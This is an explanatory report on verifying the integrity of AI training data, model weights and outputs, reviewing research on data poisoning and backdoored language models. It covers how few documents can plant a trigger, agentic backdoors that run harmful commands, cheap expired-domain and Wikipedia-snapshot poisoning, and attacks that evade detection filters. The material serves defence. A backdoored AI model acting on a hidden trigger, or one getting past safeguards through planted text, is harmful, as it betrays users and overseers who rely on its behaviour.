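# Checking the integrity of AI training data, system software and outputs

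## What integrity means for an AI system

Integrity is one of the three properties that information security protects, along with confidentiality and availability. For an AI system, it means that nobody has changed the data, software, model or outputs without authorisation, and that no change has gone undetected. Many of the methods engineers have used for decades to check ordinary files and programs also apply to AI, but they do not cover everything. An AI model learns its behaviour from data, so bad data can make it behave badly even if nobody alters a file afterwards.

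The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the usual definitions of integrity, confidentiality and availability. Its glossary entry *integrity* defines the term as "guarding against improper information modification or destruction". The entry collects wordings from many NIST documents, and some of them include accidental as well as malicious alteration, so a failing disk can break integrity just as an intruder can. NIST's practice guide *Data Integrity* describes confidentiality as preserving authorised limits on who may see information, and availability as timely and reliable access to it.

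Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, apply the three terms to AI. Stealing a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, breaches confidentiality. Knocking a data centre offline breaches availability. They define integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise a system's outputs or behaviour. They consider integrity neglected compared with the other two, because outages cost companies revenue and the research organisation RAND has mapped the ways weights can be stolen, but no comparable framework exists for tampering. They propose extending RAND's graded security levels to cover tampering.

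NIST's classification of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), uses "integrity" more broadly. It counts prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text that a model reads, as an integrity violation. Such an attack can leave every stored file unchanged, so comparing files with approved copies will not reveal it.

### From collected data to an answer

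A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) gives the example of "unbelievable", which may break into "un", "believe" and "able". The model uses its weights and the preceding tokens to compute a probability for each token that could come next. In training, a program feeds text to the model, compares its prediction with the token that followed, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The program repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Inference is the use of the finished model. The weights stay fixed, and the model answers a user's input one token at a time.

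Developers first collect text, images and code, much of it from the internet, then clean and filter it. Outsiders can reach this stage most easily, because anyone who can publish a web page can put text where a developer may collect it. Data poisoning means placing content in training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. The aim is often a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular input or condition, called the trigger. A poisoned coding model might write sound programs except when a user's files contain a particular string.

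Banerjee and Aarne cite a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text into public code repositories, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, after training on them, let users bypass its safeguards. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote, so the evidence comes largely from the attacker. Outsiders cannot tell whether planted text will survive the filters, or whether the developer will select it at all. An insider can compromise the data more reliably by replacing the filter with a worse one. Accidents can also damage data. Disks corrupt files, and a faulty script can drop or duplicate part of a collection without anybody noticing.

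Training has two stages. Pre-training, on the large general collection, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an overview of the evidence on general-purpose AI. Post-training refines the model with more specialised material, such as example answers and people's ratings of its outputs. Most of this material is private, so poisoning it usually takes an insider. Banerjee and Aarne think it likely that developers vet it less closely than web data, though they offer no measurements. If a developer trains on user feedback, however, a coordinated group of outsiders can poison it by rating bad answers highly. Developers also train on text generated by other models, and a compromised model can pass on its faults through that text. Training can also go wrong by accident, such as when a chip returns a wrong number without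 reporting an error, or when developers restart from the wrong checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights).

Training produces a set of files that hold the model's weights. An intruder or an employee can replace these files with a poisoned version from elsewhere. Banerjee and Aarne are more concerned about this "model swap" than about direct edits to the weights. Setting weights to zero or adding random noise sharply raises the model's prediction error, which developers routinely log at each checkpoint. The log is a good guard against such crude damage, but a narrow edit that did not change the average error could go undetected. The wrong weights can also go into service by accident, when a copy is interrupted or an engineer uploads last month's version.

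To answer users, an operator loads the weights into serving software and adds a system prompt, which is standing instructions that the model reads before the user's input, and often filters that block harmful material. Someone can change any of these without altering the approved weights. Banerjee and Aarne point out that a malicious system prompt could contain the trigger for a backdoor, which would then be active for every user. An operator who wants to save money can serve a smaller model under the advertised model's name. A routine software update can unintentionally change the model's numerical results. Someone can also alter the answer on its way to the user or edit it later.

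### Identity checks and soundness checks

An identity check establishes whether an object is the same one that somebody approved, while a soundness check establishes whether the approved object was free of harmful content or behaviour. The two checks need different tools, and passing one is almost no evidence of passing the other.

To check a file's identity, a program computes its hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit hash from a file of any size. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 hash. To check a model, a customer computes the hash of the downloaded weights and compares it with the value the developer published. However, an intruder who can replace the file on a website can often replace the published hash too. To guard against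 this, the developer uses a secret key to compute a cryptographic signature from the hash, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that the holder of the secret key signed that hash. The signature does not prove that the holder inspected the file or that nobody has stolen the key.

Suppose an outsider's planted documents get through the filters, and the developer unknowingly trains a backdoor into the model, then hashes the finished weights and signs the hash. Every customer who checks the download gets a match, because the identity check confirms only that they received the weights the developer signed. Only a soundness check could have caught the backdoor. A sound model can also fail the identity check. If a disk error flips one bit in an unimportant weight, the hash no longer matches, although the model behaves as well as before.

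An identity check also needs a fixed reference. Banerjee and Aarne recommend hashes and signed checkpoints to guard against model swaps, where there is an approved file that doesn't change. During training, the weights change at every step, so there is no stable reference hash. Banerjee and Aarne judge verification to be significantly harder in this case.

Even when a model is fully open, confirming its identity does not show that its training data was free of tampering. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that a developer who publishes the weights, data and recipe could still have used undisclosed data or inserted a backdoor, because nobody can confirm that the recipe produced those weights. They trained a model so that outsiders can repeat any single training step and compare the result bit for bit. This is a much stronger identity check than hashing the final file,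 but if the published data contained planted documents, the repeated steps would reproduce their effect and still match.

### Why nobody can read a model line by line

A backdoor in ordinary software is written in the code, for example as a line that accepts a secret password, so a reviewer who reads the whole program has a fair chance of finding it. Deep learning models learn from data "instead of relying on hand-written instructions", according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Reviewers can still read the program that runs a model, which multiplies and adds numbers in a set pattern. But the same program runs a sound model and a poisoned one, and only their weights differ.

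Even OPEN-1B, which is small by current standards, has 1.61 billion weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Reading them at one per second would take about 51 years and reveal very little, because a single weight does not normally stand for a rule or a fact. Each behaviour depends on a great many weights, each of which also contributes to a great many other answers. Banerjee and Aarne therefore warn that poisoned examples can bias a model without leaving an obvious trace in the finished system.

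Testing every input is also impractical. A model that uses 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers, and a trigger may be longer, or may be a situation rather than a phrase. Soundness checks therefore rely on samples and statistics, and they sometimes give wrong results.

### How often a check is wrong

Most soundness checks produce a suspicion score, and a person chooses the threshold above which the check flags an item. The true positive rate is the share of compromised items the check flags, and the false positive rate is the share of sound items it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

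A check's true positive and false positive rates mean little unless we know how rare compromised items are. Suppose 100 out of a million documents are planted, and a check has a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%. It catches 99 of the planted documents but also flags about 10,000 sound ones, so only about one flag in a hundred is correct.

Researchers often report a single number, the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen compromised item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. Because the AUC covers all thresholds, including many that nobody would use in practice, a check with an AUC of 0.95 can still miss most compromised items when the threshold is set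 to allow very few false alarms.

Banerjee and Aarne use an example to show how demanding filtering becomes for a large model. They start from about 287,000 poisoned tokens, the number in an experiment where 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. A filter with a true positive rate of 99.9% lets through one poisoned token in a thousand, so the attacker has to plant a thousand times as many, or 287 million, which is 0.00029% of a training collection of 100 trillion tokens. If the true positive rate is 99%, the attacker needs only 29 million.

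The calculation assumes that the amount of poison needed does not grow with the size of the model. The experiment supported this for models of up to 13 billion parameters (learned numbers), but the model in the example has 5 trillion, so the figures are an illustration, not a forecast. The example also assumes a false positive rate of zero, which makes the filter look better than it is. At a rate of 1%, the developer would throw away about a trillion tokens of good data.

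### Why two machines can get different answers from the same sum

Many checks repeat a computation and compare the results, but an AI system's results can differ even when no one has tampered with it. Computers store most fractional and very large numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives the example of a format with three decimal digits, in which the sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is stored as 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. The computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total.

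Double precision, the usual format in scientific computing, keeps about 16 decimal digits. In that format:

(10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 3.14 = 3.14

10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 3.14) = 0

In the first line, the two large numbers cancel exactly, leaving 3.14. In the second, the computer first adds 3.14 to −10²⁰. Neighbouring double-precision numbers of that size are 16,384 apart, so the result rounds back to −10²⁰ and the 3.14 is lost before the large numbers cancel.

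Number formats with fewer bits lose small numbers much sooner. *Hawkeye* (2026), a paper on reproducing the arithmetic of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most AI models), gives a 16-bit example in which 65,504, −65,504 and 1 add up to either 1 or 0, depending on the order of addition. Most discrepancies are far smaller. When Thinking Machines took eight numbers that should cancel to zero and summed them in 10,000 random orders, it got 102 different totals, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

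A model's answer depends on a vast number of such sums, and different machines add them up in different orders. Donaghy and colleagues explain that an ordinary processor may go through a sum from end to end, while a GPU may split it across thousands of parallel lanes and combine the parts in a different order. They distinguish determinism from reproducibility, which people often confuse. A computation is deterministic if it returns the same result every time on the same machine with the same software. It is reproducible, in their stricter sense, if it returns the same bits on different hardware. Most machine-learning software has a setting for determinism, but that setting does not make results reproducible.

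According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026), a GPU's circuits fix the order of addition within small blocks of a sum, and the software decides how the blocks combine, partly according to how many requests the machine is processing together. When the software, settings and number of requests were held constant, different cards of the same GPU model gave identical results, so the discrepancies are mostly not random. The exception was a few routines for compressed models, which add partial results in whatever order they arrive.

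Tiny rounding differences usually don't change a model's answer. But when two candidate tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text then continues from that token. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) notes that an image or text classifier can also give the same input a different label solely because it runs on different hardware.

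Hashes work well for checking stored files but poorly for checking recomputed results. An auditor who repeats a computation on another type of chip may get a different hash even if nobody has tampered with anything. The auditor can either reproduce the original order of additions exactly, which requires detailed knowledge of the hardware and software, or accept results that are close but not identical. Cankaya warns that accepting close results could let a dishonest operator pass off hidden messages or unreported work as rounding error.

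## Recording where training data came from and whether it has changed

A developer who wants to check training data later has to start keeping records on the day of collection. These records show each document's path from its source to the file that the training program reads. Nobody can reconstruct them from the finished model, and developers often can't reconstruct them from the web either, because pages change and disappear.

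### From a web page to a training file

The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) says developers should record at least where they got public training data, such as the address of the scraped page, and the date and time they obtained it. These records are useful because developers usually discover poisoned data after training, if at all. If somebody reports that a website carried planted text in a certain month, a developer with these records can check whether its crawler visited the site that month. The trade publication AI News reports that a European standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), contains the same requirement.

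The crawler then computes a hash of the document exactly as it arrived. The developer collects the hashes in a manifest, a list with one entry per document, and signs the whole list. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a paper on audio training data, the hash covers the label as well as the recording, so nobody can relabel an example without changing its hash. The scheme in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) also includes the source, the licence and a fingerprint of the preprocessing, so changes to those details can be detected too.

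Before training, developers usually run raw web pages through programs that strip out menus and adverts, remove duplicates and filter out unwanted material. Each step produces new files with new hashes, so a hash from the day of collection cannot confirm the final file on its own. The developer also needs a transformation log, which records the program's settings at each step and the hashes of the input, the program and the output. The program's hash lets an auditor tell if an insider replaced a filter. An auditor who has the input can also rerun a step and compare the new output's hash with the one in the log. This works well for a fixed rule, such as deleting exact duplicates, but less well for a filter that uses a neural network, because rounding differences between machines can push a borderline document over the threshold.

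Someone who can alter the data may also be able to alter the log. One precaution is to include the hash of each log entry in the next, so that changing an old entry changes every hash after it. A person who controls the whole log and the signing key could still rebuild the log from the altered entry onwards. *Poisoned Acoustics* therefore suggests publishing the dataset's fingerprint in a log outside the developer's control, where new entries can only go at the end. The paper lists git, a version-control system, as one option. The owner of a git repository can rewrite its history, however, so git helps only if other people keep copies.

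Write-once storage protects the files themselves by preventing anyone from overwriting or deleting them for a set period. If developers have to delete a document's text, for example for privacy reasons, they can keep its hash and still verify the rest of the manifest.

A hash reveals a change only when somebody computes it again, so developers need to re-hash stored files periodically. This also catches failing disks while a good copy may still exist. The most important time to check is just before training. In the *Poisoned Acoustics* pipeline, the training program compares the dataset's fingerprint with the recorded one before it loads any data, and stops if they differ.

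### Confirming one document without the whole collection

The SHA-256 hashes in a manifest for a billion documents take up 32 gigabytes. An auditor who wants to check one document shouldn't need all of them, and a developer may not want to hand over the collection. A Merkle tree solves both problems by combining the hashes in pairs until one remains, called the root.

Take four documents, A, B, C and D, and write H for the hash function. The developer computes:

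a = H(A), b = H(B), c = H(C), d = H(D)

ab = H(a followed by b), cd = H(c followed by d)

root = H(ab followed by cd)

The developer signs and publishes the root, which is 32 bytes long. If an auditor later wants to confirm that document C was in the collection, the developer sends C and two hashes, d and ab. The auditor hashes C to get c, combines c with d to get cd, then combines ab with cd and compares the result with the published root. If the developer had altered C, the result would differ from the root. To cheat, the developer would have to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, which is impractical.

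The auditor never receives A, B or D. Doubling the number of documents adds only one hash to the proof, so the proof contains about log₂ n hashes for a collection of n documents. For a billion documents, that is 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

Real implementations need extra precautions. The formal definition in *PrivaDE* (2025), a scheme for assessing data sold in online marketplaces, adds one tag before hashing a document and a different tag before hashing a pair of hashes. Without the tags, someone could present the string "a followed by b" as a document, and it would verify because its hash is ab. The definition also includes each document's position, so swapping two documents changes the root.

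The proof shows that C was in the collection when the developer signed the root, but not that some other document was absent. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which uses Merkle trees to record training data, also cautions that such records do not prove that the training was computed correctly. Showing that the developer trained on the recorded collection requires evidence from the training run.

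### Web pages that change after a dataset is published

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Curators distribute them this way because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion images that would take up several hundred terabytes. But the image at an address can change after the curator looked at it and before a user downloads it.

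*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) measured how easily an attacker could use this gap. When a website's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and serve different images from the old addresses. The researchers estimated that $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M and 0.10% of another dataset, COYO-700M. COYO-700M was already vulnerable when it was released, because its curators had spent nearly a year collecting it and some domains had expired during that time.

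These amounts were enough to affect a trained model. The team replaced 1,000 images in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it, and the model misclassified the chosen target image in 60% of trials. They also bought some of the expired domains, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 dataset downloads over six months that an attacker could have poisoned. They looked for signs of earlier attacks of this kind and found none. The prices and percentages are from 2022 and 2023, and each dataset's exposure changes as domains expire and people buy them.

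They proposed a defence in which curators publish a hash of every image and download software discards any image that no longer matches. This stops the attack, but it also rejects images that have changed harmlessly, for example because a website compressed or resized them. The researchers measured how many images the check would reject from Conceptual Captions 3M, a 2018 dataset for which they had the original files. Of its 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a strict check would have discarded 62% of the images still available.

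A perceptual hash, which stays the same when an image changes only slightly, would keep more of the images. But an attacker can design a poisoned image to have the same perceptual hash as the original, so the check would not protect against deliberate tampering. Curators who want both security and a complete dataset have to distribute the images themselves and take on the costs and legal problems that led them to publish lists instead.

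Publishing hashes also doesn't help if nobody checks them. Two older face datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, already had hashes. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each dataset and found only one per dataset that could verify the hashes.

After the researchers contacted them, the curators of six datasets, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions 3M, added SHA-256 hashes of the images. The researchers also added a verification option, off by default, to img2dataset, the download tool that made about three-quarters of the requests they had recorded. When they updated their paper, three large datasets released since its first version, including Falcon RefinedWeb, had no hashes.

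### Standard formats for dataset records

Since then, the most visible progress has been in how curators describe datasets. Croissant is a format for a small machine-readable file that accompanies a dataset and lists its contents, creators and licence. MLCommons, the association that maintains it, released version 1.1 in early 2026 with a standard way to record provenance. Its *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) recommends PROV-O, an existing web standard that links each piece of data to its sources, the processes that produced it, and the people or software responsible. One example records that a file came from a web crawl, when the crawl finished and which organisation ran it. A curator can attach such a record to a whole dataset, a file, a column or a single value.

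Croissant also has a field for each file's SHA-256 hash. MLCommons strongly recommends filling it in for datasets with fixed versions, and leaving it empty for files that are still changing. If the file is a list of web addresses, its hash can reveal changes to the list but not to the content at those addresses. LAION had earlier made a similar mistake by publishing hashes of the addresses and captions, which couldn't reveal changes to the pictures.

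According to MLCommons (2026), 700,000 datasets have Croissant descriptions, and the dataset platforms Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML include them. The figure doesn't show how many descriptions contain hashes or a usable history, since both are optional. Platforms can also generate a description automatically from a dataset's existing documentation, in which case the description has the same gaps as the documentation. The provenance features were only weeks old when MLCommons gave the figure, so most of those descriptions probably lacked them.

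A filled-in field can also be wrong. In the specification's opening example, the values in the SHA-256 fields are 32 hexadecimal digits long, half the length of a real SHA-256 hash, so no file could match them. This error is harmless in an example, but in a real dataset it would make the check useless. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) says, in guidance updated in March 2026, that methods for tracking every change to a dataset since its creation are still being developed.

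### What the 2025 government guidance asks for

*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency, the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends most of the record-keeping steps above. It advises organisations to keep provenance records in a signed database that only accepts additions, although it acknowledges that they may need to delete old material. Organisations should sign a dataset when they take it in, and whoever revises it later should sign the revision. Organisations should add a new entry documenting any lasting change to an item, such as cropping an image. When they open the database for a training run, they should verify its certificate. If verification fails, they should stop the run and audit the whole database.

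For datasets that consist of web addresses, the agencies adopt the hash defence from Carlini and colleagues. The agencies also want curators to download the listed content again periodically and remove or flag anything that has changed. This is a sensible addition, because a curator who kept the original image can judge whether a change is harmless, while an ordinary user can see only that the hash doesn't match.

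The agencies offer much less for general web crawls, which supply much of the text for language models. No curator approved a version of those pages, so there is no trusted original to hash. The agencies suggest accepting material only if it appears on many different websites. An attacker would then have to compromise many sites, but the developer would lose everything that appears on only one. The agencies advise organisations that cannot check crawled data properly to avoid it for now, but a company training a large language model is unlikely to follow that advice.

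### Data from other models and from contractors

When a model generates training data, the developer needs to record which model it was. A useful entry gives the exact version, the prompt, the settings and the time, along with a hash of the weights if the developer has them. If somebody later discovers a backdoor in that model, the developer can find and remove everything it generated. The Croissant specification includes an example of labels recorded with the name and version number of the program that generated them, though this information is only as reliable as the person who entered it. A developer who buys text from a remote AI service usually can't hash the weights, and has to trust the provider about which model produced it.

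The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends preferring real data to generated data because it is concerned about bias, but real data can also be poisoned.

When contractors write example answers or rate a model's outputs, developers need to record who produced each item. Croissant can link every label to the person who produced it. If one worker turns out to have been careless or dishonest, the developer can recheck that person's work without discarding everyone else's. Under the UK code, developers should document the sources of their fine-tuning data and human feedback, and must assess any outside provider they work with.

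The NSA and its partners suggest that buyers require a formal certificate stating that a dataset is free from known compromised data. The word "known" makes this a weak promise, since a supplier who never looked for poisoned data could sign it honestly. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends the more direct precaution of keeping purchased data on an isolated system and testing it before moving it anywhere else. If the supplier signs the data and the buyer checks the signature on delivery, they can later establish whether a change happened before or after the handover. The buyer still depends on the supplier's own records for anything earlier, because a hash taken on delivery cannot reveal, for example, that a contractor used a chatbot to write answers it sold as human work.

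### Poisoned documents with valid hashes

All these records describe the data as it was when somebody first hashed it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that hashes and signatures verify data only against its source and do not cover changes made before publication. Text planted on a page before the crawler arrived therefore passes every later check.

This can happen on Wikipedia even when volunteers correct a page quickly. Developers train on periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia, and a malicious edit made shortly before a snapshot may end up in it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned up to 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way, though they expected account bans and limits on editing to keep the real figure lower. They proposed holding back each snapshot while trusted moderators make corrections. They estimated that waiting a day instead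 of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits that editors catch from 50% to 90%.

The delay helps because it comes before anyone publishes the snapshot and its hash. Once a poisoned snapshot is published, editors can repair the live article within minutes, but the snapshot will keep matching its hash. Finding the planted text then requires checking the document's contents.

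## Searching training data for planted content

Hashes and provenance records can't reveal text that somebody planted before the crawler collected it, so developers have to search the documents themselves. The less text an attacker needs to plant, the harder it is to find. A large experiment in October 2025 suggested that a few hundred documents could be enough, however big the collection was. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that would be an enormous amount of text, hard to place on the web and fairly easy to notice.

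### How few documents can plant a backdoor

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training data. These documents taught the model to produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase. They chose gibberish because they could measure it during pre-training, without first turning the model into an assistant.

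The researchers trained half of the models on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule. Among these, the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but the same number of poisoned documents. The other half, all of the two smallest sizes, were trained on 10 or 40 tokens per parameter. They ran every combination three times.

To measure success, they had each model continue 300 text excerpts with and without the trigger, and calculated the perplexity of what it wrote. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of its n tokens, then:

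perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n)

A perplexity of 50 corresponds to choosing between 50 equally likely tokens at each step. The researchers treated a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text had visibly deteriorated by then.

The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250 or 500. In the successful attacks, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data.

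The team then tried a different backdoor on Pythia, a 6.9-billion-parameter model whose developers have published checkpoints from throughout its training. They resumed training with documents that made the model switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned documents. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset, gave a similar result. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough each time to make the German backdoor work in over 80% of tests.

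Further training on clean data weakened the German backdoor in Pythia slowly, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. Corrective training worked much better. Fine-tuning Pythia on 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers almost eliminated the backdoor. The researchers meant this to imitate how developers train models to refuse harmful requests. It is a reasonable test for a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, since developers already train against those, but they wouldn't know to correct a behaviour they had never thought of.

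The largest model in the experiment was far smaller than today's leading models, and producing gibberish is an easy behaviour to learn. Anthropic, whose researchers took part, says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours such as writing insecure code, which earlier work found harder to implant. It also argues that getting any text into the training data is harder for an attacker than adding more of it, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make the page longer. Souly and colleagues put their documents straight into the training data, so they did not test how hard it is for an attacker to get text included.

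### What later experiments found

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor behaviour, in which an agent runs a harmful command. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then post-trained them on clean data as agents that run commands on a computer. When poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, at least one of 32 attempts produced the harmful command for 92.7% of test prompts with one kind of trigger and 10.5% with another.

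A rate of 0.1% corresponds to about 500,000 of their documents, or 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. When Hu and colleagues used the weaker trigger and 2,500 documents, the backdoor worked on 1.4% of prompts. With 50,000 documents, it worked on 0.8%. They ran each test once and attribute the lower success rate with more documents to noise. The harmful command therefore seems much harder to implant than gibberish, although even a 1.4% success rate could matter for an agent with millions of users.

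Hu and colleagues also say that the backdoors in the 2025 experiment survived later training, but the German backdoor nearly vanished under corrective training.

The evidence on model size is mixed. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the success rate for the stronger trigger rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest, although all the models had trained on the same amount of data. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a small fine-tuning study, also found that a model with 7 billion parameters needed fewer poisoned examples than one with 1.5 billion. But in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues planted a preference for one company over a competitor and found that larger models lost more of it in post-training. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while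 one with 709 million kept less than 15%.

The number of documents may also matter less for other kinds of damage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that the loss in a model's general quality follows an approximate power law in the poisoned share of the data. The 250 documents were enough for one simple backdoor, but other attacks may need far more. Nobody has ruled out that a larger model would need fewer.

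### Why a random sample misses a few hundred documents

Suppose a collection of 100 billion documents contains 250 planted ones. If an auditor reads a random sample covering a fraction f of the collection, the chance that the sample contains at least one planted document is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)²⁵⁰

For a sample of 1 million documents, f is 0.001% and P is about 0.25%. To raise P to 95%, the auditor must raise f to about 1.2% and read 1.2 billion documents. A person reading one document a minute without breaks would need about 2,300 years. The sample would contain about three planted documents on average, and the reader would still have to recognise them.

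Sampling works much better against large-scale poisoning. If one document in a thousand is planted, a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one.

Provenance records can also make a small search practical when there is reason to suspect a particular source. If all 250 documents came from one website that supplied 10,000 pages, checking about 120 random pages from that site would give the same 95% chance. Checking 120 pages from every website would be as impractical as sampling the whole collection.

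### How accurate a filter would have to be

Software can check every document, but it has to be extremely accurate. In Banerjee and Aarne's example of a 100-trillion-token collection, an attacker has to plant 287 million tokens to get enough of them past a filter that catches 99.9% of poison. If the filter also flags 0.1% of sound text by mistake, the totals are:

Poison flagged: 287 million × 0.999 ≈ 286.7 million tokens

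Sound text flagged: 100 trillion × 0.001 ≈ 100 billion tokens

Poison as a share of everything flagged: 286.7 million ÷ 100.3 billion ≈ 0.29%

Banerjee and Aarne assume 1,150 tokens per poisoned document, while Souly and colleagues report an average of 1,680. Using the higher figure raises the poisoned share of the flagged text to about 0.42%, so more than 99% of that text would still be sound.

A developer could probably discard 0.1% of its data without much harm, since ordinary quality filters remove far more. The larger problem is that the developer could not tell from the flags whether anyone had poisoned the data. The filter would flag about 100 billion tokens in a clean collection and 100.3 billion in a poisoned one, and no one could review that much text by hand.

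A second filter would help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. If both had the same error rates and the developer discarded only text that both flagged, the developer would lose 100 million sound tokens instead of 100 billion. Most of the discarded text would be poison. But about twice as much poison would get through, because each filter would miss some that the other caught. Two filters that rely on similar signs would also tend to make the same mistakes.

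These calculations assume that a filter catches a fixed share of whatever an attacker writes. If an attacker has a copy of the filter, they can test text against it first, and the 99.9% figure no longer applies. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend keeping filters secret and dividing the work among teams so that no single employee knows the whole system. They acknowledge that this slows the teams down and could lead to worse filters.

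### What filters catch in practice

Developers already filter web text for quality, using rules about length, repetition and language, and classifiers trained to recognise good writing. Graf and colleagues tested whether these filters also remove poisoned comments. They added such comments to saved copies of web pages and processed the pages with the tools used for Dolma 3, an open training collection. Of the pages whose poisoned comments survived text extraction, 5.5% passed every filter, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments. The filters removed most pages of both kinds, so they reduced the amount of poison but did little to distinguish it from ordinary comments.

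Graf and colleagues estimate that planted comments could reach the training data through about 0.13% of crawled pages, which is almost twice the share of Dolma 3 documents that come from Wikipedia. The same text planted in online adverts would not get through, because adverts don't appear in the text that crawlers extract.

Some developers have a model rewrite web pages before training on them. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the kind of gibberish that Souly and colleagues used, but about two-thirds of planted claims survived.

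In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested two filters designed specifically to find poison in fine-tuning data. One flags examples containing words that occur unusually often in the suspect data compared with a reference dataset. The other uses a language model to judge each example. They tested each filter in a basic version, for a defender who knows nothing about the attack, and in an informed version, for one who knows exactly what to look for.

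| Poisoned data | Defender informed? | Caught by word frequency | Caught by the judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples with a conspicuous trigger word | No | 100% | 100% |
| Facts that give a model Hitler's persona | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Innocent-looking examples about Israeli dishes | Yes | 0% | 100% |
| Phantom Transfer, four datasets | No | 4.1–5.1% | 0.1–1.2% |
| Phantom Transfer, four datasets | Yes | 4.3–5.4% | 1.4–5.8% |

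The first three rows show that both filters work against some older attacks, but even then false positives are a problem. On clean data, the basic word-frequency filter flagged 3.6% of examples and the basic judge flagged 7.8%. A company with 50,000 fine-tuning examples might accept losing about 4,000 of them to the judge. Applied to 100 trillion tokens, the judge would discard almost 8 trillion, and running a language model over all of them would be expensive.

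### Looking for examples that don't fit

Another approach needs no description of the poison. A program converts each example into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then searches for examples whose embeddings differ from the rest. Activation clustering sorts the examples into groups and flags any unusual group. Spectral signatures finds the direction in which the embeddings vary most and flags the examples furthest along it. SPECTRE refines this method by reducing the poison's influence on these statistics. Isolation Forest repeatedly splits the data at random and flags examples that end up alone after a few splits.

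Draganov and colleagues tested all four outlier methods against Phantom Transfer, an attack that makes a model favour a chosen person, country or religion. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 Mini on the data left after filtering, then asked it 50 versions of a question about its favourite person or thing. The model named the attacker's choice in 30% to 82% of answers, depending on the dataset and method. The range was 36% to 78% when the researchers instead removed a random tenth of the data, so the outlier methods made little or no difference.

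This test was hard for outlier detection, however, because nearly all the Phantom Transfer datasets consisted entirely of poisoned examples, which left no clean majority for the poison to stand out from. We can infer little from the results about how well the same methods would find 250 strange documents in a huge web collection. There, the difficulty would more likely be false positives, because the web contains a lot of strange text that nobody planted to harm a model. Poison can also look ordinary, as in Hu and colleagues' experiment, where the most effective documents read like normal technical writing.

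### Poisoned data that looks harmless

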